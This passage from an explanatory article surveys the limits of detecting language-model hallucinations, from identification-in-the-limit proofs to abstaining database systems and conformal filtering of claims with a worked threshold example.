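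A different collection of worlds defeats every detector. One world contains all positive whole numbers, and the others stop at some point: {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. The model can output any positive whole number, so it hallucinates in every world except the unlimited one. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector must at some point guess "does not hallucinate", because the real world may be the unlimited one. If it does so after 50 numbers, the adversary repeats those 50 until the detector changes its guess, which it must do because the real world may stop at 50. Then the adversary continues with 51. The adversary can repeat this forever, so the guesses never settle.

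### Why detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a collection exactly when some program can identify the real world in the limit from true statements. Their proof builds each program from the other.

At each step *t*, a detector can take an identification program's current guess at the real world and check the first *t* statements in a fixed numbering of all statements. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in *G* but not in the guessed world. Once the guess has settled on *K*, the search eventually reaches any false statement that the model can output.

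The other direction is harder. An identification program can rule out any world that lacks a statement the adversary has shown, but from those statements alone it can't rule out a world that contains every true statement and some false ones. In the first number example, the world of all numbers fits whatever the adversary shows. The program therefore runs a copy of the detector on each remaining world, as if that world were a model's output. The detector eventually reports a hallucination for any world with extra statements, and it reports none for the real one. The program picks the first world in the numbering that passes both tests.

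True examples can show that a world contains too little, but not that it contains too much. An incomplete list has the same weakness.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a collection allows identification exactly when each world in it has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it also contains. The number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers. The unlimited world in the second example has none, because any finite set of numbers also fits into a world that stops at some larger number. According to Karbasi and colleagues, few collections meet Angluin's condition. But every finite collection does, so the impossibility depends on having infinitely many possible worlds.

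Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones, because a generator can avoid statements it is unsure of, while a detector has to judge whatever the model outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite worlds, a program can learn to output only new true statements from some point on. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that on some collections Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method covers only a vanishing share of the true statements.

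### What labelled false statements add

In a second version of the game, the adversary shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is then possible for every countable collection. The detector keeps a list of the statements labelled false and checks whether the model can output any of them. If the model can output a false statement, that statement eventually appears with its label, and the detector's guess is correct from then on. If the model can't, the detector never raises a false alarm.

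This detector is a growing blocklist. The closed-world assumption provides the same labels without an annotator if the list of true statements is complete.

Karbasi and colleagues see their result as support for training models on human feedback, in which people mark bad output. But the theorem requires every false statement to be correctly labeled eventually, which no annotation project could achieve. They leave open how many labels a reliable detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

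### What "in the limit" leaves out

Success in the limit means that the detector eventually stops making mistakes, but this can take arbitrarily many steps, and in general the detector can't determine when it has happened. With labelled examples, a report that the model hallucinates is final, but a report that it doesn't means only that the detector has found no hallucination so far. The theorem also doesn't provide an error rate or a way to judge a single claim, which is what a user usually needs.

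The game assumes that the examples contain no errors, every statement is clearly true or false, and the detector has unlimited computing power. Detection fails even under these favourable conditions, which makes the impossibility result stronger. But the assumptions also weaken the positive result, because real detectors don't have these advantages.

The impossibility result also covers only detectors that must eventually stop making mistakes, whichever world and order of examples the adversary picks. It does not rule out a detector that catches 95% of false claims in ordinary use. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could tell if the share of false output exceeds a threshold. Allowing some errors is known to help with generation. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that, for some uncountable collections, no generator can be guaranteed to eventually stop making errors,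 but one can keep making them at a rate that falls to zero.

### A system that answers only from a database

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a simple system that never hallucinates in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and responds to everything else with "I don't know". If the database entries are true and the calculator works, it never gives a false answer. The Licensing Oracle applies the same principle to a model's prose.

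The database system does not contradict the impossibility result, because its designer chooses the output and includes only statements already known to be true. In the detection game, an adversary chooses the model's output, and the detector has to classify statements it cannot look up. The database system never has to classify a claim outside its list. For example, when asked for an unlisted person's birthday, it gives no date.

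Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large body of text. They prove a lower limit on how often such a model errs. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit assumes that the model's probabilities match those of the text it imitates. It does not apply to the database system, which does not imitate ordinary text and answers "I don't know" far more often.

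The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable is partly about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a proof that lists all computable models and all inputs, then defines the correct answers so that each model is wrong on at least one input. The paper calls refusing to answer a sign of incompleteness. Its proof rules out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that abstains whenever it would be wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) criticises an earlier theorem of this kind for treating every error as a hallucination.

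The database system's guarantee is of little use if the database is small, and a large database needs a lot of storage. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies systems that must tell known facts from a very large number of other possible claims. It proves that a system can avoid all false acceptances only if it has unlimited memory or rejects everything. A database comes close to the first option by storing each entry in full. A model that compresses its facts must accept some false claims or reject some true ones, whatever confidence threshold it uses.

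Ordinary models also lose some correct answers when they abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the questions, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20% and correct answers from 37% to 34%. This method reduces errors but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

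### Filtering an answer to a chosen error rate

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, let the developer set the rate in advance. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns labelled examples into a guarantee without assumptions about how the model works. It filters an answer in four steps:

1. Split the model's answer into claims.
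2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. Delete every claim whose score is not above a threshold.
4. Merge the remaining claims into a new answer.

In their main tests, GPT-4 answered each question five more times, and a claim's score was the number of those answers that contained it.

To set the threshold, the developer collects answers to *n* questions and has people label every claim in them as correct or not. For each answer, the developer notes the highest score that any false claim received, because a threshold at that level would remove all the false claims. The developer then sorts these *n* scores and uses the *k*th smallest as the threshold, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate:

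*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new question, the guarantee is:

probability that every retained claim is correct ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and the highest score given to a false claim in each is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For α = 0.2, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. If a new answer has claims that score 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, the system keeps the first two and removes the others, even if the claim that scored 0.65 is true.

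The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, although nobody knows which claim it is. Its score brings the total to ten and is equally likely to have any rank among them. There is an 80% chance that it is among the eight lowest, in which case the threshold removes all the new answer's false claims.

Stricter targets need more labelled answers. Nine are too few for α = 0.05, because *k* would be 10 and there are only nine scores. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled answers. With 50 answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

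The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random numbers, but a poor one deletes more true claims. A developer could therefore use this procedure to set a matcher's threshold, scoring each claim by its similarity to the closest list entry. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models matched or outperformed language models that rated their own confidence, while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

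Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed about half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the gain was similar, and the filter removed about 10% of the claims.

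This guarantee uses the labelers' standard of correctness. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and labeled a claim false if they could not verify it, so they treated missing evidence much as a closed-world checker would.

Other methods with similar names give different guarantees. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. With a limit of 10%, every ten-claim answer could contain one false claim, whereas under Mohri and Hashimoto's rule with α = 0.1, at least 90% of answers should contain none. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) returns a set of answers and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least one is correct, but the others may all be false.

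### When the statistical guarantee fails

The argument about ranks requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They are exchangeable if they are all drawn at random from the same stream of questions, but no longer are if users turn to new topics or the developer switches models.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. If 90% of questions are about famous people and 84% of those answers are fully correct, the average is 80% even if only 44% of answers about obscure people are fully correct. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* reports that filtered answers were substantially less reliable on subjects likely to be underrepresented. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), its method extends the guarantee to chosen groups of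 prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the labelled answers differ from the new ones. They set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. They also replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, which sharply reduced the share.

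Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the labelled answers brought the share back to the target. But it also made the threshold so strict that the filter removed every claim from many more answers. The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct, which can hide this loss. If a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and 24 of the other 40 are fully correct, its success rate is 84%, but only 60% of the answers that still contain claims are fully correct.

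A change in the facts can also break the guarantee. If a model's knowledge is out of date, all five repeated answers may give the old fact, so the false claim gets a high score and passes. The developer has to label new answers to correct the threshold.

Deleting claims one by one can also leave a conclusion without the steps that support it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this for chains of reasoning. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), the method uses a graph of which claims depend on which, and the true dependencies may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples answers in a way that favours high-confidence claims instead of deleting claims. It reports more useful answers than filtering at the desired level of factuality, especially when claims depend heavily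 on each other.

### The guarantees compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Claims covered | What it needs | True content lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection from true examples | Nothing, for most collections | The model's whole output, judged together | Every true statement, eventually | None, because it removes nothing |
| Detection from labelled examples | A correct verdict on the model after an unknown time | The model's whole output, judged together | A correct label for every statement, eventually | None, because it removes nothing |
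| Database with abstention | No false answers | Listed facts and results of its calculations | True entries, exact lookup and a correct calculator | Everything else |
| Conformal filtering | No false claims in at least 1 − α of answers, on average | Any claim that the system can extract and score | Labelled answers from the same stream as the new ones | True claims that do not score above the threshold |

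When users start asking about obscure subjects, the database answers fewer questions, but its answers are still true. The filter may keep answering while its error rate rises above α, and its output does not show when this happens. A developer who cannot predict what users will ask therefore has a reason to prefer the database, if it covers enough of their questions to be useful.

The filter's error rate α also can't be compared directly with the earlier limit for an imperfect list, because α applies to whole answers and the list's limit applies to single claims. If at most 4% of accepted claims are false and each answer has ten claims, up to 40% of answers could contain a false claim. Guaranteeing that at most 10% of answers do would require a limit of 1% per claim.
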